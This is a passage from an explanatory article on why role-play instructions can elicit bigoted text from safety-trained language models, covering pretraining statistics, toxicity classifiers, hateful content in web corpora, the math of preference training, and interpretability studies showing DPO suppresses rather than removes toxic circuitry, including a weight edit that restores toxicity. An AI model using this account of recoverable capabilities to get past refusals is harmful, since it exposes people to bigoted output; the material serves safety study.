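# Why role-play can draw bigoted answers from safety-trained language models

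## How a chatbot is trained and how its prejudice is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer as polite assistants. If a user directly asks one of them to insult an ethnic or religious group, it will normally decline, but if the user first tells it to speak as somebody else, it may write the insult. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, are the same in both cases, and only the text before the answer differs.

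### From predicting text to answering questions

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it computes a conditional probability distribution,

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

which gives each token in its vocabulary a number between 0 and 1, with all the numbers adding up to 1. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability should fall on "Paris". After "My grandfather always said that", it spreads over thousands of tokens, and their order depends on what the earlier text has established about the grandfather. To write, the program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and computes again.

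Pretraining first shapes these probabilities. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and keep adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, gives a figure of about 22 trillion tokens for the pretraining of some of them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all positions, of $\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model that gave the true next token a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, while one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or decent, so predicting a racist forum post well lowers the penalty just as predicting an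 encyclopedia entry does.

The result is a base model, which treats an instruction as text to complete, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Given "How do I boil an egg?", it may well continue with "How do I poach one?", because lists of questions are common on the web. It can also continue text from many kinds of speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the people in it, with their goals and writing styles. In their view, post-training selects and refines one such character, the assistant.

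Post-training is everything developers do to turn the base model into that assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict tokens, but from examples that pair an instruction with a good response (the egg question, followed by the steps). In preference training, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, such as a curt and a helpful reply to a complaint, and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model to make answers that the reward model scores highly more probable. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they adjust the language model directly from the annotators' comparisons, without a reward model.

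Safety training is the part of a chatbot's training that teaches it to withhold harmful output. Its most visible result is refusal. If a user asks for a joke that demeans immigrants, the assistant declines and may offer a different joke. A prompt that gets the assistant to give the withheld answer anyway is called a jailbreak.

Developers who build a product on the model can also steer it with a system prompt, which is text that the system puts before the user's messages, such as "You are the help desk of a bank. Answer only questions about accounts." *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a study of what developers can and cannot delete from a trained model, calls this a generally imprecise way to keep content out of the output. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Like an instruction to play a role, it is part of the text so far, to the right of the bar in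 the formula above.

### Directions inside the model

The model turns text into probabilities through a long computation. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer of the network reads the current vector and adds its own result to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the vector at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A later layer can therefore remove what an earlier one added only by adding something that cancels it.

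Many properties of the text seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. The calculation is short enough to do by hand if the stream has only three numbers instead of thousands. Suppose that refusal varies along the direction $\phi = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1, and that a hateful request produces the vector $h = (2, 1, 3)$. The projection of $h$ onto $\phi$ measures how strongly refusal is present:

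$$\phi^\top h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 3 = 2.0.$$

A request for a recipe might produce $(-1, 1, 3)$, whose projection is only 0.2. Researchers can also subtract $2.0\,\phi$ from the first vector, which leaves $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$, with a projection of zero and the third number unchanged. If the model then complies with the hateful request, the direction helped cause the refusal.

Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may be one of several structures with that effect, so finding it does not rule out a role for other parts of the network.

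### Suppression and removal

A developer who wants a model to stop writing bigoted text could try to suppress that output or to remove the model's ability to produce it. Suppression makes the output less likely but leaves in place what the model needs to produce it. Removal changes the internal structure that produces the output, or prevents that structure from forming, so that no prompt can elicit the output. A user who asks only plain questions could not tell whether the output had been suppressed or removed.

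The easiest way to tell whether a model has lost an ability or is concealing it is to change only the prompt. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes an ability as concealed if a prompt, a password or a trigger recovers it without any update to the weights. By this test, a model that writes hateful text when given a role-play instruction, but otherwise refuses, still has the ability. Failing to recover an ability is weaker evidence that it is gone, because there may be a prompt that works but that nobody has tried. Researchers therefore also use a probe, a small separate classifier that tries to read the supposedly missing information from the model's residual stream, or they train the model briefly on the missing material and see how fast the ability returns. Quick relearning suggests that most of the underlying structure was still there.

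Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied both processes using an artificial grammar, so that they knew exactly what the models could forget. They trained small models on sequences from the grammar, deleted half of its rules, and continued training on sequences that used only the other half. The share of deleted rules in the models' output soon fell from about one half to almost zero. Inside the models, however, a deleted rule and its surviving synonym still produced nearly the same vector. The models could also still use deleted rules in the preceding text to predict what came next, an ability that decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

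Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, doubled the number of steps to suppression but quadrupled the number to internal forgetting. According to Luo and colleagues, the training signal pushes the output steadily in one direction, so the distance it moves grows in proportion to the number of steps. They attribute the drift in internal representations to random noise that accumulates over the updates. Such a random walk covers a distance that grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

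They found a similar pattern in a model that learned English and French and was then trained on English alone. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. The model recovered French at once if the researchers reintroduced it before the internal representations had decayed, but relearned it much less readily after that. These experiments used small models and supervised fine-tuning on narrower data, with no hateful content and no preference training. The results make it plausible that safety training by default suppresses behavior without removing it, but they don't prove that this happened in any particular chatbot.

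A quiet output can mislead in other ways. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows this with a toy network that compresses sixteen features into four numbers. In one set of 100 networks, two features, A and B, shared a single axis and pointed in opposite directions. After training to silence B, the output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it at about chance level (0.505, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Restoring one number, the output's bias term, raised this to 0.815. Another intervention also made the B output larger, but that output responded more strongly to A than to B, so the apparent recovery was false. Similarly, a persona that makes a chatbot abusive towards everybody is poor evidence that the chatbot has stored an association with one group.

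Researchers disagree about how thorough unlearning must be. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* counts some unlearning methods as erasure because prompts no longer recover the knowledge, though it accepts that light fine-tuning can bring part of it back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves "true forgetting" for a model that would withstand even an attacker with access to the weights, and describes this as an open challenge for large models. The first standard is enough when users can only type prompts, but not when anyone can download the model's weights.

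Leaving hateful material out of the training data does not reliably prevent a model from producing it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that retraining without certain documents guarantees only that those documents had no influence on the model. The model may still produce similar content by generalising from the rest of its data. For example, a model that had never read a given hateful essay could write something close to it from what it knows about insults and stereotypes.

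### Four things that go by the name of bias

In work on language models, "prejudice" refers to at least four things. Whether a developer has suppressed or removed a model's prejudice depends on the meaning used.

Toxic wording is openly abusive language, such as insults, slurs and threats. It need not involve any social group, so abuse aimed at a football referee counts. A model shows explicit bias when it agrees with a prejudiced statement when asked directly, for example by saying "yes" to the question of whether women make worse engineers. Implicit bias appears in associations or decisions when nobody has mentioned prejudice. For example, a model might recommend a lower starting salary when the name on an otherwise identical CV changes from Greg to Jamal, even if its answer is polite.

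Some bigoted output is faithful portrayal. When a novelist asks for a scene with a segregationist sheriff in 1950s Mississippi, the model writes lines that such a man would speak, which are bigoted and may contain toxic wording. Whether the model has done anything wrong depends on the request and on how the scene treats the sheriff, so it can't be judged from the lines alone. This case is hard for anyone studying role-play because an instruction to speak as a bigot is, taken literally, a request for an accurate portrayal of one. The failure is clearer when the instruction did not ask for bigotry, as when a model told to speak as an ordinary member of one nationality starts insulting another.

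### What a toxicity score measures

Most large measurements of role-play have relied on automatic scores, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. It gives each new text a score from 0 to 1, meant to estimate how likely readers are to find the text rude, disrespectful or hateful. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

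The score is hard to interpret. Jigsaw normalised scores against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real body of text, and according to Hartmann and colleagues a score does not correspond to severity or to the share of annotators who would agree. Researchers then use a threshold, often 0.7, to classify text as toxic or not, and they seldom justify their choice. The system scored only the first 501 characters of its input, which is a serious limitation for chatbot answers several paragraphs long. It also does not account for who is speaking, to whom, or why, so the sheriff's lines get the same score in a novel as in a threatening letter.

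Perspective's errors affect some groups more than others. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, scored pairs of sentences that should score about the same. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you", a spelling closer to African American English, 0.24. It gave "You're white" 0.25 and "You're black" 0.43. A version of Detoxify, an open-source alternative, gave the same two sentences 0.25 and 0.89, even though its makers had built that version to reduce such bias. The training labels are part of the cause. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that annotators' judgements of toxicity in hate speech datasets correlate strongly with signs of African American English, and classifiers learn this correlation. Mentions of minorities have a similar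 effect. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of toxic output, gives "I'm a gay man" as an example of a harmless sentence that detectors score as too toxic, and attributes this partly to their reliance on individual words.

Reliance on words also causes the opposite error, in which hateful text scores too low. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge, and *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that it underestimated the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as annotators with more racist beliefs did. A persona can therefore score high for speaking African American English without saying anything hostile, or low while arguing in measured academic prose that some peoples are inferior. Differences in average scores between personas reflect dialect and vocabulary as well as prejudice, and they are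 more trustworthy when someone has also read a sample of the answers.

Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing each change. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* texts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, and they judge that no available replacement offers both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify uses Jigsaw's training data, and OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name. Once Perspective closes, nobody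 will be able to score new answers with the tool used in older studies, including the 2023 study that assigned personas to ChatGPT.

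## How pretraining on internet text stores prejudice

A language model can learn a prejudiced association just by learning to predict text. If writers often put a hostile word beside a group's name, a model that predicts their text well will make that word probable in the same place.

### From counts to probabilities

Take an invented people, the Norlanders, and a training collection with 10,000 sentences that begin "Norlanders are". In 300 of them the next word is "thieves", so

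$$P(\text{thieves} \mid \text{Norlanders are}) = \frac{300}{10{,}000} = 0.03.$$

The collection has just as many sentences about their neighbours, the Sudlanders, but "thieves" follows in only 10, a proportion of 0.001. Pretraining pushes the model towards these proportions because they give the lowest average penalty. The model becomes thirty times as likely to call Norlanders thieves, although the counts contain no information about who steals.

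Suppose now that 1,000 of the Norlander sentences come from a forum whose members hate Norlanders, and that 270 of these continue with "thieves". The other 9,000 come from newspapers, travel guides and other ordinary pages, and 30 of them continue with "thieves". The probability of "thieves" is then 0.27 on the forum and 0.0033 elsewhere, so the average of 0.03 is accurate for neither.

With only the bare phrase to go on, the model can do no better than the average. Earlier text can reveal who is writing. Imagine that a complaint about newspapers hiding the truth comes before 40% of the forum sentences and 2% of the others. When the model meets that complaint, the probability that the writer belongs to the forum rises from 0.1 to

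$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.69.$$

If the complaint affects the prediction only by giving evidence about the writer, the probability of "thieves" becomes $0.69 \times 0.27 + 0.31 \times 0.0033 \approx 0.19$. The complaint makes the insult about six times as likely, even though it mentions neither Norlanders nor theft.

A model that ignored such clues would predict worse. If it always answered 0.03, its average penalty for predicting whether "thieves" comes next would be 0.135. If it could always tell the forum from the other sources, the penalty would be 0.078, about 40% lower. Training therefore favours weights that detect a bigoted writer and predict what that writer will say. This calculation illustrates Marks and colleagues' point about simulating the people in a forum. A real network uses the same weights for many phrases instead of keeping a table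 of counts, which lets it generalise beyond the sentences in its training text.

Even outside the forum, "thieves" follows "Norlanders are" more than three times as often as it follows "Sudlanders are". The model therefore learns that a certain kind of writer insults Norlanders, and it also learns a weaker association between the insult and the name, whoever is writing.

### The same pattern in real collections

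In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked for this kind of link in C4, a filtered copy of one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions, each naming people from two ethnic groups and asking, for example, which was a bad driver. The model's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab".

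The gap also varied by source. It was 7.5 percentage points in C4 as a whole, 4.5 in New York Times articles, and absent from Al Jazeera articles. This fits the split between general and speaker-specific associations, but the comparison covers only two groups. War reports can also put grim words near "Arab" even when the reporter isn't hostile.

Models that predict text better seem to learn more of these associations. *StereoSet* (2020), which tested whether pretrained models prefer stereotyped completions, found that stronger language models also had higher stereotype scores. It attributes this to real-world text, which probably contains the same stereotypes, so the result may be unavoidable as long as models learn from such text.

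### How much hateful text there is

Estimates of the hateful share of training text differ by a factor of about a hundred, largely because auditors count different things. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) ran three hate speech detectors over 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl. *RealToxicityPrompts* used Perspective to score the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge three million pages and separate those that promote hatred or violence from those that only report or discuss it. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma, the open collection behind the OLMo models. Language models picked out candidates, another model rechecked them, and an expert on extremism read 30.

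| Audit | Text examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl | Flagged by a hate speech detector | 4.0–6.4%, depending on the detector |
| *RealToxicityPrompts* | GPT-2's training text | Perspective score of 0.5 or more | 4.3% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb | Promotes hatred or violence | 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.3% |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis | Dolma | Extremist or hateful | About 0.05% |

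The higher figures include much that is not hate speech. One of the three detectors only counted words from a list, and another often flagged pornographic pages that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. The lower figures miss some hateful pages. When Mendu and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human experts, it found only 61% of the pages the experts had classed as promoting hatred or violence, and the check included just 43 such pages. Nikolaev and Mattheis had no practical way to recheck the documents their first models rejected, so they call their estimate a lower bound. Their expert confirmed 16 of the 30 documents as extremist or hateful.

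Even the smallest share, one in 2,000, comes to 2.5 million of the about five billion documents in Dolma that aren't code. Allowing for a tenfold overcount, Nikolaev and Mattheis still expect hundreds of thousands. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) point out in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* that samples can also miss rare clusters of hateful pages. They built a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of web text in four languages so that auditors could examine all of it.

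Some hateful text gets into the training data through the methods developers use to find good text. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit and treated a link's popularity there as a sign of quality, but members of hateful communities also vote on links. *RealToxicityPrompts* traced at least 63,000 of the documents to links in communities that Reddit had banned or restricted access to, even though OpenAI had already used a blocklist of offensive communities.

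### What routine filters remove and what they pass

Developers rarely train on unfiltered web text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports, identifies eight strategies for removing harmful text. Most of this removal is ordinary data cleaning rather than the deliberate filtering that some researchers use to make a model safer.

One method is to block web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a collection whose makers identified adult pages with a list of about 3.7 million entries, the kind schools use to control internet access. Hateful text is more scattered across sites. The documents that Nikolaev and Mattheis's expert confirmed all came from different sites. Most of the openly extremist sites supplied only one document each to the sample, and many of the other hateful texts were comments on message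 boards and information sites. A developer who blocked every well-known extremist site would still collect those comments.

Word-list filters match words regardless of context. C4's filter discarded every page containing any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. This reduced the dataset from 395 million pages to 365 million and cut its tokens by about a fifth. Dodge and colleagues found that the filter disproportionately removed pages in African American English and pages about LGBTQ people.

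Developers also use a model trained on Wikipedia to score pages by how well it predicts them, and treat the predictable ones as good writing. Luccioni and Viviano sorted their pages into thirds by this score. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 1.36% of the whole sample but only 0.42% of the best third. For hateful terms, the share fell only from 6.38% to 6.19%. A fluent essay on racial hierarchy can resemble an encyclopedia article closely enough to score well.

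A comparison of finished collections shows the same pattern. In Mendu and colleagues' figures, sexual material falls from 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl to 0.5% in C4, while pages that promote hatred or violence rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. Their share can rise because filters also discard a lot of harmless junk, such as shopping pages.

Classifiers do not catch all the prejudice that word lists miss. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. All four filters passed 2,948 sentences that a model built to moderate chatbots flagged as toxic or as misrepresenting a group, though some of these are probably false alarms. One sentence that passed the filters accused a political party of using asylum as a cover for bringing in huge numbers of foreigners to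 help it win elections. It contains no abusive word, and the study classed it as a political viewpoint that a developer should keep.

That sentence shows why polite prejudice gets through filters. It contains nothing that a word list would catch, and people disagree about whether to remove it. Nikolaev and Mattheis's expert found a related case in Dolma, where one text was meant to make extremist ideas seem normal. Writers often word such texts to avoid breaking platforms' rules.

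The same filters remove harmless sentences. Stranisci and colleagues had two annotators review 500 sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged, though the researchers had deliberately chosen many on which the filters disagreed. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

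Removing harmless mentions of a group can strengthen a hostile association. If a filter deleted 3,000 of the harmless Norlander sentences and missed all 300 hostile ones, the probability of "thieves" would rise from 0.03 to 0.043.

Even a filter that removed every hateful page would leave examples of how bigots speak, because journalists and historians quote them and novelists invent them. Mendu and colleagues found that pages that discuss or report hatred and violence without promoting them make up 1.2% of Common Crawl, 2.8% of C4 and 3.5% of FineWeb. Their share grows with filtering because filters preferentially keep news and other edited writing. A model can therefore learn to associate bigoted language with a particular kind of speaker from text that condemns that speaker.

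### What base models write when prompted

Gehman and colleagues built *RealToxicityPrompts* in 2020 to measure how readily pretrained models produce abusive text. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and cut each one in half, which left prompts of about twelve tokens. GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL then wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt. Perspective scored the continuations, and the researchers counted those scoring at least 0.5 as toxic.

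After a harmless prompt, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 across the models. After a toxic prompt, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.90. For GPT-3, the chance was 0.50 after a harmless prompt and 0.87 after a toxic one.

These figures are much higher than the rate for a single continuation. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce at least one toxic result in half of the sets of 25. The harmless prompts were also unusual. The researchers drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity. About half of the full sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the opening halves were, so at least a third of the 77,000 harmless prompts came from sentences that Perspective scored as toxic when complete. The test shows that innocent openings can lead to abuse, but not how often they do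 in everyday use.

The results for CTRL show how strongly a prompt can affect a model's output. CTRL's developers trained it to follow a label naming the kind of text to write. Given only the Wikipedia label, it produced much less toxic text than the other models. With a harmless prompt from the test added, it still had a 0.44 chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

Some prompts led all five models to write text that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. The harmless prompts among these often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". After an opening quotation mark, the model has to predict the words of a new speaker instead of the narrator. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a later, larger Google model, also found that the toxicity of a continuation closely followed that of its prompt.

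Mendu and colleagues ran a comparable test on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, all released in 2024. They took 10,376 openings from web pages, each cut at the point most likely to lead to harmful text, and generated one continuation for each. On average across the models, GPT-4o labeled the result hateful or violent for 1.0% of safe openings and 64.8% of openings that were already hateful or violent. The second figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o judged the opening and continuation together, so a hateful opening could be enough to get the label.

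The two tests differ in scoring, prompts and number of attempts, so comparing them cannot show whether base models have become less hateful since 2020. In both, the results depended heavily on the opening. Chat models continue the same kind of prompt far more mildly. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested five chat models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and measured toxicity rates of at most 5.9% after toxic prompts and 1.9% after harmless ones.

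### Facts, stereotypes and slurs

Most nurses in the United States are women, so a model that expects "she" in a story about a nurse has learned something true. The argument that these models have only learned statistics, and that reproducing statistics is not prejudice, is most plausible for accurate associations like this one.

But the model learns how people write, which can differ from how the world is. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied Dolma, the text used to train the model OLMo. They counted male and female words in sentences that named any of 220 occupations. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and women were under-represented compared with official US employment figures. The base version of OLMo reproduced this shortfall and slightly enlarged it. Even if the proportions were correct, the model could not infer from them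 whether a particular nurse is a woman.

Stereotypes are less likely to be accurate, because their frequency in text reflects how often people repeat them. In *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022), a study of stereotypes in India, annotators judged whether pairs of a group and a trait were stereotypes. The more annotators called a pair a stereotype, the more often the group and trait appeared in the same sentence in Wikipedia and in a collection of Indian English. These counts include sentences that mock or deny the stereotype. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) acknowledges that some associations come from real data, but it also found that a model's attitudes to groups change quickly when researchers train it on different text. The groups had not changed, so at least some of those attitudes must have come from the choice of text.

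A slur names a group and expresses contempt for it. It makes no factual claim that could be accurate, and the only statistic it reflects is how often certain people use it. A model needs to know slurs to recognise abuse in a comment or explain an old pamphlet, and this knowledge is not in itself prejudiced.

The defence therefore works for much of what a model learns about bigoted speakers, such as the 0.27 in the Norlander example, which is a correct prediction about a hateful forum. But the defence does not work for the general association, which can affect text in which no bigot is speaking. If an employer asks a model to assess a Norlander applicant, the extra weight on "thieves" may lower the assessment even though the employer didn't ask for a prejudiced answer.

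## What safety training changes inside the model and what it leaves

Preference training lowers the probability of answers that annotators dislike. But developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which contains the associations learned in pretraining. That penalty limits what the training can change, even if the rest of it works perfectly.

### What the penalty preserves

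Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gave answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before preference training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability afterwards. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual goal as finding the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

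The first term is the average reward. The second contains the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and a model trained for reward alone could end up giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

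A little algebra gives the best possible $\pi$. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The products $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1, so we divide each of them by their total, $Z$. This gives a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*$, and the quantity becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training cannot change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$:

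$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential is always greater than zero. Any answer that the original model could give therefore keeps some probability, however low its reward.

Suppose that somebody asks for a joke about Norlanders, the invented people of the previous section. The original model gives a bigoted joke 30% of the time and a harmless one 70% of the time. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, which Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, describes as the usual default for DPO. If the harmless joke earns 0.5 more reward, $Z$ cancels and the odds of a bigoted joke become

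$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times e^{-0.5/0.1} \approx 0.429 \times 0.0067 \approx 0.0029,$$

which is a probability of about 0.3%. Now suppose that the user words the request in an unfamiliar way, and the reward model scores the two jokes only 0.1 apart. The odds are then $0.429 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.158$, and the bigoted joke keeps a probability of about 14%.

The best solution keeps the bigoted joke's probability above zero. Lowering the probability increases the reward at a constant rate, but it increases the penalty at a rate that grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

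The size of the gap depends on how consistently annotators choose between two answers. In the model of preferences that Rafailov and colleagues use, a gap of $g$ means that annotators pick the better answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to 62%, and a gap of 0.1 to 52%. If annotators rejected the bigoted joke 95% of the time, the gap would be about 3, and the joke's ideal probability would be less than one in a trillion. On requests like those in the training data, the remaining probability may therefore be too small to matter. The danger is greater for prompts where the reward model barely separates the two answers, which may include unusual role-play instructions.

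DPO has the same ideal result. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for $r$ to express the reward in terms of the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the original's. $Z$ cancels again when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so they can adjust the language model directly until its implied rewards fit the annotators' choices.

A real training run only approximates this result, because it uses a limited set of prompts and the network has to generalise from them. The formula describes only the model's output, so researchers have to take measurements inside the model to find out whether training removed whatever produces bigoted jokes or only suppressed it.

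### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made such measurements on GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million parameters, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They first used a Jigsaw collection of 561,808 labelled comments to train a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using only the model's residual stream. The probe correctly classified 94% of a held-out portion of the collection. Its weights form a vector that gives a direction for toxicity in the model's internal space.

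The next step was to find the parts of the network that push the residual stream in that direction. Each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers has a block of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector and a value vector. The neuron takes the dot product of its key vector and the stream, as in the projection calculated earlier, and a large result activates it. It then adds its value vector to the stream in proportion to its activation, which raises the probability of some words and lowers that of others.

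Lee and colleagues collected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe. Several promote obscenities, and others promote words such as "delusional", "arrogant" and "coward". When they broke the collection into its main components, one consisted of sexual vocabulary, much of it about women.

To test whether these vectors cause toxic output, the researchers had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that tend to draw extremely toxic text. The average Perspective score was 0.453. Subtracting one of the most toxic value vectors from the last layer lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's vector lowered it to 0.245.

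They then trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and the rejected one came from using the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxic text. The average toxicity score fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

But training had hardly changed the weights. Every part of the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic value vectors were still there, but training had shifted the residual stream that reaches their neurons, making those neurons much less active.

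For example, suppose a toxic neuron has the key $(2, 1)$ and the stream is $(0.3, 0.4)$. Their dot product is $0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0$, so the neuron is active. An offset of $(-0.3, -0.3)$ changes the stream to $(0, 0.1)$ and lowers the dot product to 0.1. The neuron now adds little of its value vector, although its key and value vectors have not changed.

The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Training moved these neurons' value vectors slightly in the opposite direction to the offset, so multiplying them by negative activations gave contributions in the offset's direction. Thousands of these small contributions together moved the stream away from the toxic neurons' keys.

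Lee and colleagues then undid the effect. They multiplied the keys of the seven value vectors most similar to the probe by ten. In the example above, this raises the product from 0.1 back to 1.0. The average toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, close to its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

This experiment is direct evidence that DPO left the model's means of writing toxic text in place. It is weaker evidence that the offset explains the whole improvement, since multiplying toxic keys by ten might make almost any model more toxic. Because the researchers edited the weights, the experiment does not show that a prompt could have had the same effect.

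### Small shifts across the whole network

In a follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, found the first account incomplete. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, then set only chosen neurons in each original model to the average activations they had after DPO. If those neurons were responsible for the improvement, toxicity should fall about as much as it had under DPO.

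Changing the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched the toxic direction reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The table gives average Detoxify scores, so they are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' Perspective scores.

| Model | Original model | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | All four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
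| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The last column covers a much larger set of neurons. Across the four models, 52% to 58% of all neurons pushed less strongly towards toxicity after DPO, and the others pushed more strongly. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that pushed less strongly into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation is normally positive or negative.

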